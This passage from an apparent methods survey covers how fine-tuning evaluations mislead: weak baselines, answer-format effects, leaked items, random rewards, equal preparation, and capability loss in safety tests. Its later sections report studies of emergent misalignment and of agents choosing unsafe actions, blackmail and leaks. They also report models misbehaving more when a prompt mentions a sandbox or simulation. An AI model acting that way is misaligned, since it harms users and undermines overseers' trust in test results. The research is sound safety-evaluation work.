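| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, retrained | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, retrained | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The standard method leads by 3.8 points on maths, but SRFT has the highest average on the other three benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the standard method averaged 43.7 on maths, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method.

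Repeated runs would not have exposed the faults. The faulty baseline had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across three seeds, so its 5.7-point shortfall was about 12 standard errors, and a significance test would have strongly supported the wrong conclusion. The faults came to light because Limozin and colleagues trained the same baseline with different software.

They could not confirm the exact baseline setup for ReLIFT or HPT, and did not test whether a mixed-policy stage after correct supervised fine-tuning would help. The developers of the five methods do not appear to have published a reply.

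#### Baselines with poor settings

SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, was ten times lower than the other studies used. With better settings, SRFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning across six benchmarks fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The same problem affects variants of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the model's existing weights fixed. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and found that the variants' advantages over original LoRA largely disappeared when every method used a well-chosen learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how such an advantage can arise. On one group of classification tasks, original LoRA's average score rose from 54.2 at the lowest learning rate to 90.8 at the best. Several variants outperformed it at low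 rates, but their lead shrank as original LoRA approached its best score.

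## How fine-tuning moves one benchmark, and what equal preparation reveals

A condition's lead can persist across repeated runs and against a well-trained baseline and still be specific to one benchmark. Suppose A's eight-point lead over D on maths is like this. A's training may have improved its mathematics, or it may have taught A to put its answers where the scoring software reads them. Either effect would recur every time the researchers retrained A, so they can't distinguish the two with further runs and have to change the test or the training.

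| What the training changed | How this moves one score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The software finds more of the model's answers | Score the stored replies again with different software |
| Familiarity with the task | The model knows what kind of answer the test wants | Give every condition the same short training on the task |
| Match between training data and benchmark | The model gains on that benchmark's topics and style | Add a second benchmark of the same skill from another source |
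| Exposure to leaked items | The model recalls answers it has seen | Use new or reworded items |
| Reply length or refusals | The model runs out of space or declines to answer | Count the cut-off, refused and unreadable replies |
| Other skills | Forgetting lowers the other scores, so this one stands out | Test skills that the training data did not cover |

Varying the amount of training data also helps. A model can usually learn an answer format from very few examples. If it gains as much from 100 examples as from 10,000, it has probably learned a format or started to use a skill it already had. A gain that keeps growing with more data is better evidence of new learning, although the model may only be learning more about that one benchmark.

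### Answer format

Benchmark software often uses a short program called an *answer extractor* to find the answer in a model's reply. Maths training commonly teaches a model to put its final answer in a box with a formatting command. The base model may give the same answer in an ordinary sentence, and an extractor that reads only boxes will mark it wrong. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the extractor.

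Lyu scored the same stored replies to 500 ARC-Challenge science questions with two answer extractors. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points when the extractor accepted only boxed answers, but by 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in the text. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point gain, came from moving answers from the text into a box.

Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Changes in format therefore accounted for 82% of the original gain. When language models replaced Lyu's extractor on a sample of the replies, the figure was 77%.

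The format change raised scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, so in a score table it would look like a gain in general capability. But on the maths benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, nearly all the readable replies from both models already had boxed answers, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

The 82% is not a general estimate for published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. With another public extractor that also looks for letters in the text, the gain on the same ARC-Challenge replies was only 1.0 point. In a larger pair of models, with 32 billion weights, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly all its answers when asked.

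The check takes little work because it needs only the stored replies. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how many of the base model's answers it can extract, and scoring the replies again with a second extractor. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains from different extractors differed by a median of 15 points.

A low score can mean that a model has the knowledge but can't use it in the format being tested. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a language model learned to handle different question formats during its original training. The model could complete sentences by step 70,000 and answer multiple-choice questions by step 99,000, but it could not handle negated multiple-choice questions until step 868,000. Facts it could produce in one format did not always appear in another when the researchers expected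 them.

### Data chosen to match a benchmark

Training data can favour one benchmark without containing any of its test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with benchmark-targeted ranking, which compares web documents with a benchmark's training examples and keeps the most similar ones, normally a tenth of the collection. The researchers built one dataset for each of ten benchmarks and another for all ten together, then trained a model with seven billion weights from scratch on each. The table shows part of the results.

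| Data chosen to match | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 79.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Every dataset gave the best or tied-best score on the benchmark it was chosen to match. Choosing data to match HellaSwag instead of MMLU raised the HellaSwag score by 10.7 points but lowered the MMLU score by 24.3. Scores on related benchmarks rose together. For example, models trained on data chosen for ARC-Easy also did well on other tests of science knowledge.

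When we apply the variance decomposition to the ten single-target datasets and all ten benchmarks, differences between the datasets' averages account for only 12% of the sum of squares left after removing benchmark difficulty. The estimated variance of the shared effect is 1.2, compared with 43.6 for the interaction and noise together, which gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.21. The experiment was designed to produce a large interaction, because each dataset targeted a different benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets may differ less sharply.

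Leaked test items do not explain these gains. In a separate check on data aimed at all ten benchmarks, the average score was 62.5 when documents that overlapped with the test sets were left in and 62.3 when they were removed. So researchers who find no copied test items in their training data have ruled out only one kind of benchmark-specific gain.

A good average over ten benchmarks may not carry over to others, so a second set is a useful check even when the first covers several skills. In longer training runs, training on the data aimed at all ten gave an average of 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for a standard filtered dataset. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted data gave 44.2 and the standard dataset 46.3. Training on data chosen to match those 39 gave 46.4 on them and still reached 65.0 on the original ten.

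This experiment varied the original training rather than fine-tuning. The same risk arises in fine-tuning whenever researchers choose data by checking which examples raise their benchmark scores.

### Leaked items and spurious rewards

If a model has memorised the answers to some test items, its score on those items doesn't measure skill. Suppose it would normally get half of a test's items right but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Its expected score rises from 50% to 65%. The 15-point gain should disappear on new items of the same kind and difficulty.

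The most direct precaution is to compare the training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items in 12 groups of benchmarks, searching first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks with a similar meaning. This kind of search can't show whether test items were in the base model's original training data. All conditions inherit any such leaked items, but fine-tuning in one condition may make the memorised answers easier to produce, so its score can still rise more than the others.

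This possibility is part of the dispute over the gains that Shao and colleagues got by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. A low baseline may account for part of those gains, but they also vary between base models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

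*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained very little. The researchers add that the official chat template substantially lowered the Qwen base model's score, so part of the gain from training may come from correcting a poor match between the model and its prompt.

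There are three main explanations for the gains.

- **Amplified habits.** The algorithm that Shao and colleagues used limits how far a single update can change the model. They argue that this limit, called clipping, creates a bias towards behaviour that the base model already favours. If the favoured behaviour suits maths problems, as code-style reasoning does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rises even though the rewards contain no information.
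- **Leaked items.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that spurious rewards can also help without leaked items. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, but this is not enough to explain the improvement.

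The explanations are compatible, because a model can recall a leaked problem and also have a useful habit that training strengthens. The reconstruction test is good evidence that MATH-500 items were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show how much of the score gain came from them. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

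*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removes the maths problems from the training prompts. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts containing random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. After 500 training steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two kinds of prompt, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that an instruction can draw out a skill the model already has, and that some random updates then make that skill easier to use.

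Researchers can use this effect as a control by also training a model with random rewards, keeping the prompts and number of steps the same. If this model gains as much as the others, the correct rewards were not needed for the gain. The comparison should include at least two base models, since random rewards may produce a large gain in one and none in another.

### Length, refusals and lost skills

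A limit on reply length can also create a score gap between conditions. Lyu stopped every reply at 2,048 tokens. Replies from one small base model almost always reached that limit, so the extractor could read too few answers for a fair comparison. Fine-tuning that only taught such a model to finish within the limit could raise its score by many points. Researchers can repeat the comparison with a higher limit, or separately score the items that every condition finished.

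Refusals need a separate count because most evaluation software marks them as wrong. If a model refuses 20 of 100 harmless medical questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, its score is 60%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered is 75%. Both figures are needed, since a model could raise its accuracy on answered questions by refusing every hard one.

Changes like these can happen even when a model's overall rank improves. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared the internal features of Gemma-2-9b-it with those of a version trained further on human preferences. Features related to instruction following increased by 151.7%, and those related to managing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) fell by 68.5%. The model's behaviour may not change as much as its features, but the feature changes indicate which skills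 to test next.

### Train-before-test

Re-scoring replies can remove a difference in answer format, but it can't make up for a model's lack of practice with a task. Developers increasingly include examples of benchmark-like tasks in a model's original training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task*. Unlike training on the test items themselves, this is legitimate, but it can make one model family look more capable than another when it has only had more practice. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing.

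Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Separate the data.** Each benchmark needs training examples, validation examples for choosing settings, and test items for the final score.
2. **Train a fresh copy for each benchmark.** Every model makes five passes through the training examples, using LoRA. The researchers tried three learning rates and let the validation score choose the rate and the checkpoint.
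3. **Test the copy on that benchmark.** A model that has prepared for a maths benchmark takes only that benchmark. Another copy of the original model prepares for the next one. This gives 61 × 24, or 1,464, final copies.
4. **Compare the rankings.** The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Kendall correlation for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The mean correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without preparation to 0.76 with it, and 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs agreed more closely. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Natural Questions had disagreed most with the other benchmarks, and its average correlation with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component's share of the variance increased from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone.

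Zhang and colleagues also put five worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models. This raised the mean correlation to 0.61, an increase a little over a third as large as the one from fine-tuning. Noise explains some of the original disagreement. When they treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, the correlation without preparation rose to 0.58, while the correlation with preparation hardly changed, at 0.77.

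#### Did the preparation create the agreement?

The extra training might have created a new common factor, such as how well each model responds to LoRA. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the original models by their perplexity on text published in 2025, after all the models had been released, and compared this ranking with the benchmark rankings after preparation. The mean Kendall correlation was 0.78 for base models, about as high as the agreement between prepared benchmarks. The perplexity scores were measured on models that hadn't been prepared, so the preparation can't have created this agreement.

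For instruction-tuned models, the correlation was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The evidence is therefore weaker for the kind of model most fine-tuning studies compare. Even for base models, the correlation doesn't show that the common factor is a specific skill, since larger models trained on more data usually do better on both measures.

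### How much of the shared axis is size

The 61 models have between 70 million and 14 billion weights. That range is wide enough to produce a large shared axis even if benchmark rankings of models of the same size were only weakly correlated. Zhang and colleagues report the mean Kendall correlation within groups of at least five models of similar size.

| Size in billions of weights | Without preparation | With preparation |
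|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Preparation increased agreement in every group, but the correlations afterward were still much lower among the larger models. At seven to eight billion weights, a common size in fine-tuning studies, two benchmarks ranked only about 64% of model pairs in the same order after preparation, up from 60%.

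Preparation reveals a strong common ranking among models that differ greatly in scale, but leaves much of the disagreement among models of similar scale. The Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and preparation raised their mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models range only from six to nine billion weights, and the computing power used to train them differs by less than a factor of two. Their correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suggest the narrow range of computing power as a possible reason.

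Most fine-tuned versions of one base model differ even less than the Yi models do. The study has no group of several such versions, but it includes 24 instruction-tuned models along with their base models. After preparation, 13 of the 24 rank directly next to their base model on the first component, and 17 rank below it. Many of these pairs remain close together, so the shared axis may not separate two fine-tuned versions well.

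The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They left out seven that require generated text, because these were expensive to run and too hard for small models. They dropped five more because more than a fifth of the models did not improve with preparation, and one because its original ranking of the models correlated negatively with the rankings from nearly all the others. Leaving out benchmarks on which preparation often fails may make the method look more effective than it is. Of the 24 that remained, only two require generated answers, and none tests long programming tasks or open-ended conversation.

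### Using equal preparation on one's own conditions

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's *potential*, its score after preparation, from its performance as released. Potential matters to a developer who intends to adapt the model further, but one who will release it without more training needs the original score, because users won't prepare the model before using it. Researchers who compare fine-tuned models should normally report both scores.

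Suppose the researchers give A and D the same short training on each benchmark in the invented table. On maths, A rises from 54 to 61 and D from 46 to 53. On instruction following, A rises from 66 to 77 and D from 74 to 78. The eight-point gap on maths remains, so lack of practice with the test probably doesn't explain it. The gap on instruction following shrinks from eight points to one, which suggests that D's lead came mostly from something A could learn quickly.

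The second gap changes by 7 points. With three runs of each condition and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of that change is about 2.3 points if the noise before and after preparation is independent. The change is therefore about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. With only one run of each condition, the standard error would be 4 points and the result would be unclear.

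A practical version of the method would also include the following.

- **The base model as an extra condition.** If preparation lifts the base model to the level of the fine-tuned versions, their original lead was easy to acquire.
- **The same examples and the same choice of learning rates for every condition.** With four conditions, three runs, four benchmarks and three learning rates, the researchers need 144 short trainings.
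- **Several amounts of preparation.** Measuring the gap after 50, 500 and 5,000 examples shows how quickly it closes.
- **A second benchmark without preparation.** If A practises on one instruction-following test and catches up with D on another with a different format, it has probably learned more than the first test's format.

#### Erasing a real difference

Preparation can hide the effect that researchers want to measure. Suppose they want to know whether training on 5,000 maths problems makes a model better at maths, and condition A trained on them while D did not. If both then train on 50,000 more problems, the upper limit in the study by Zhang and colleagues, D receives ten times as much maths training as A originally had. The gap may disappear because D has learned the same mathematics. This is like giving the treatment to the control group of a medical trial just before measuring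 the results.

The extra training could also overwrite what a model had learned earlier, or push all the scores so close to 100% that the test can't distinguish the models. A gap that remains after preparation is therefore more informative than one that vanishes. If a gap vanishes after a few dozen examples that teach little except the format, familiarity with the format probably explains it, but if closing the gap takes thousands of examples, the researchers can't tell whether the models became familiar with the format or learned the skill being tested.

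### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training examples, and when another dataset is used instead, the choice of dataset can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared a small maths model with 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

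Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first learns the format by practising on one problem with a known answer. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, writing 32 replies to each. The software rewards the replies that agree with the most common answer. With this method, MATH500 scores varied by less than one point across different choices of the first problem, and the correlation between model scores on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

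To check whether training on test questions led to memorisation, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the gains were not specific to the questions used in training.

The first stage can be essential. On a medical benchmark, one model trained without it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because agreement earned the reward even when the answer was wrong. The method also doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs can look completely different. However, it takes less time than ordinary preparation. In one test on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

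Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After all the models were given the same preparation, the gap nearly vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions and kept a consistent lead.

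Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. The answer box is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lyu found almost no format gain on MATH-500 with box-only extractors. But the second stage runs for 300 steps of the same general kind of training that produced several of the fine-tuned versions, so it may have taught the base model what those versions had already learned. Qwen2.5-Math is also the model family that gains from random rewards, so it is especially uncertain whether its improvements come from practice or new skill.

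The scores before preparation also came from different publications, while those afterwards came from a single setup, so some of the gap may have disappeared because the testing changed. The new setup cut replies off at 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead despite that limit, so its advantage is better supported than the claim that the other versions had no advantage.

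## Capability loss and changed behaviour in safety evaluations

When a fine-tuned model gives more false answers than its base model, the training may have changed its *disposition*, meaning what it tends to say when it could say something else. The training may also have damaged its ability to recall facts or understand questions, which would make it less capable without making it less honest.

The invented figures below show how two versions of a model can reach the same score on a test of factual honesty.

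| | Base model | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False answers on facts it knows | 5% | 5% | 22.5% |
| False answers on facts it doesn't know | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False answers overall | 19% | 33% | 33% |

Version X has lost knowledge, and version Y has become less honest. To tell these changes apart, researchers can first ask for each fact in a plain question, then count false answers in the safety evaluation only for the facts the model got right. By this measure, X answers falsely 5% of the time and Y 22.5%. The method assumes that the model answers the plain question as well as it can. If training has taught a model to answer wrongly everywhere, it will look as if it has lost knowledge.

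Capability loss can also make a model look safer. A model that can no longer program will fail to write working malware in a safety test, and the test will record the failure as good behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

The distinction is central to research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Most later studies have used the same kind of test, in which a language model judges the answers to a few open questions.

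In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that safety evaluations can make a damaged model look misaligned. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, it appears outside the training domain, and it reflects changed behaviour rather than lost capability.

Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared every version with its base model:

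**shift = (misaligned rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every scored answer is now misaligned. The shift is divided by the room left for the rate to rise, which enlarges changes that start from a high rate. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate was already 0.70, so an average rise of 12 points became a shift of about 0.4.

Several precautions limit the influence of capability loss. Two language-model judges rate each answer for coherence as well as behaviour, and incoherent answers don't count towards the misaligned rate. The researchers leave out items that overlap with the training domain, such as requests for malware after training on insecure code, and drop a behaviour if fewer than 100 items remain.

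The researchers also run each version on three capability tests that need no judge: ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and IFEval (instruction following). They leave out any test whose subject appears in the training data. If the average score on the remaining tests falls by more than 5 points while misalignment rises, they flag the result as possibly confounded. They resample the items to calculate bootstrap intervals for the behaviour shifts and the capability changes.

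| Model | Average behaviour shift | Capability change (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

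Two models exceed the 5-point limit for capability loss. Ministral is one of them, so part of its large shift in behaviour may be due to lost capability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability, but its behaviour shifted no more than that of Gemma-3-12B, which lost none.

The near-zero shift for Qwen3.8-27B is only weak evidence that the model resists misalignment. The model did not hallucinate more even after training on hallucinated answers, although that check had only 23 items. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, LoRA, changed too little of this model's unusual architecture.

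#### Does lost capability explain the shifts?

Capability loss is most likely to be mistaken for misalignment on hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, because EMERGE scores these against a reference answer. Across models and datasets, the correlation between capability change and the shift in behaviour was −0.27 for hallucination, −0.07 for sycophancy, −0.16 for deception and −0.04 for discrimination. Larger losses thus tended to go with larger shifts, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variance.

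Matched controls give stronger evidence. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a second version of the model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The four behaviours shifted by an average of 0.261 after the bad answers and −0.023 after the good ones. Capability fell by 1.36 points after the bad answers and rose by 0.14 after the good ones, a gap of 1.5 points. Even if each of those 1.5 points turned into a misaligned answer, a rate that started at 0.5 would shift by only 0.03, compared with the observed difference of 0.28.

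That calculation assumes that the loss is no larger on the knowledge and skills that the behaviour tests use. The deception items allow a partial check, because some concern facts the model should know and others concern facts given in the prompt. The shift was 0.451 for the first group and 0.400 for the second. A model doesn't need to recall facts given in the prompt, so forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the rise in deception.

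The average capability change can also miss a large loss. Training on wrong maths answers lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points, but the researchers excluded GSM8K from the average for that dataset, and the average of the other two tests rose slightly. The low GSM8K score could reflect lost mathematical ability or a learned habit of giving wrong answers, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Such a habit could also have contributed to the 10.6-point drop in ARC-Challenge scores after training on incorrect legal advice.

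The bootstrap intervals are narrow (0.560 to 0.569 for Ministral's average shift) because they reflect only the choice of items. The researchers trained each combination once, so a model's profile after training on one dataset could change with a different random seed, as harmfulness scores did in the study by Fraser and colleagues.

### What a flat capability average can hide

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had to rule out the opposite error, in which damage to a model makes a safety method look effective. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only when a special token appears. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with that token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. On tests outside the training domain, its misalignment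 rate was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model given the same prompts but not the documents.

The researchers checked for capability loss by averaging scores on eight benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025, GSM8K, IFEval, CUTE, PIQA and PopQA. They report that scores on most of these varied little across all the methods, and conclude that catastrophic capability loss is not an obvious explanation for the safety results.

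A flat average is good evidence against a general collapse, which would lower most of the eight scores, but weaker evidence against smaller losses. If IFEval fell by 14 points and the other seven benchmarks each rose by 2, the average would not change. An 8-point loss on one benchmark alone would lower the average by only 1 point. O'Brien and colleagues also report each benchmark separately, which makes these changes easier to find. But they did not set a margin for an equivalence test, so "narrow band" is a description rather than a statistical result.

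The average of the eight capability benchmarks can also leave out a skill that a safety test depends on. StrongREJECT, one of the study's safety tests, scores answers to forbidden requests partly on how specific and convincing they are. A model that had become worse at writing detailed explanations would therefore look safer on it. The average may not show that loss, because most of the benchmarks require only short answers that are right or wrong. The most useful addition to StrongREJECT would be a set of harmless requests that need equally detailed answers.

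Another experiment in the study gives more direct evidence that the model could still misbehave. When the researchers added the words "in quarantine mode" to the test prompt, without the special token, the misalignment rate rose from 0.17 to 0.37. "Simulation" and "sandbox" raised it to 0.33 and 0.27. The weights were the same in every case, so inability can't explain the lower rate under the ordinary prompt. Before the risky-advice training, the rate was 0.02 under all four prompts.

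### Adjusting for capability by regression

Researchers can also try to remove the effect of capability statistically:

**safety score = constant + b × capability score + c × treatment + remainder**

The treatment variable is 1 for runs with the fine-tuning under study and 0 for comparison runs. The coefficient *b* is the change in safety score that goes with one point of capability, and *c* is the difference in safety score between treated and comparison runs of equal capability. Suppose treated runs score 10 points lower on honesty and 6 points lower on capability, and *b* is 1. The capability loss then accounts for 6 of the 10 points, and *c* is −4.

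Noise in the capability score biases this estimate. If only half the variance in measured capability among runs of the same condition reflects real differences, the regression estimate of *b* will be about 0.5. The estimated contribution of capability will then be only 3 of the 10 points, and the estimate of *c* will be −7. More capability items and repeated evaluations reduce this bias.

Small samples are a second problem. With six conditions, a correlation that adjusts for capability must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.81 without the adjustment. Even much larger comparisons have little power. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 released models on four safety benchmarks for agents. After adjusting for a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, they found no significant correlation between the safety scores and success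 on ordinary tasks. But with about 19 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting an adjusted correlation only if it was at least 0.62, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The adjustment is also hard to interpret when the fine-tuning changes capability. In the example, the fine-tuned model is 10 points less honest, and users will experience the full drop. A *c* of −4 estimates only the part of that drop that is not caused by the change in capability. The full difference is relevant to deciding whether to release the model, and the adjusted one to claims about its dispositions.

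Even as an estimate of disposition, *c* can be wrong if something else affects both scores. For example, an unlucky training run might lower both capability and honesty. The regression would then compare a treated model that lost capability because of its data with an untreated model of equally low capability, which probably had an unlucky run. That run would also have made the untreated model less honest, so the treated model would look more honest by comparison than it should. Matched controls avoid this problem because researchers can compare all the runs of each kind without selecting them by capability.

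### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers can also exploit the link between safety scores and capability by presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*. They calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as a capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with results on many safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

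| Benchmark | What a high score means | Spearman correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.43 |
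| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. They recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with general capability and look for measures where it is low.

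The scoring rule can determine how strongly a safety score correlates with capability. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave very different results. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy itself, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while RMS calibration error, which measures only the match, correlated at 0.20. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast within R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, more than five of the 21 models did.

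One objection to removing capability from safety scores is that capability is part of the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks assess the potential to cause harm, so GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons. On this view, WMDP's strong negative correlation with capability is a correct result. Ren and colleagues agree that greater capability increases such risks, and they don't treat a low correlation as proof that a benchmark is good.

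Later studies also suggest that a model can know what is safe and still not act on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several benchmarks on which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, and others with preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more. In Wang and colleagues' data, the capability score correlated negatively (−0.44) with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

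The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from chat models as different as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Mixtral 8x22B, so they do not show what a change in score means among fine-tuned versions of one model. For example, TruthfulQA scores followed capability closely among the released models, but in EMERGE's version of the benchmark, the misaligned rate shifted by 0.30 after fine-tuning while capability fell by little more than a point. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers hold the model constant, but they worry that other researchers will later ignore that restriction.

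### Is there a general axis of misalignment?

If one axis governed all kinds of misaligned behaviour, a test of sycophancy would also predict changes in deception and dangerous advice. EMERGE is the most direct evidence for such an axis. Domingues and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the behaviour shifts of the 104 model-dataset combinations. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours had positive loadings, between 0.24 and 0.39. The participation ratio was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the behaviour labels.

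Domingues and colleagues describe studies that attribute emergent misalignment to a few directions in a model's internal activity, which researchers can strengthen or weaken. One such direction could cause many behaviours, but this explanation remains disputed.

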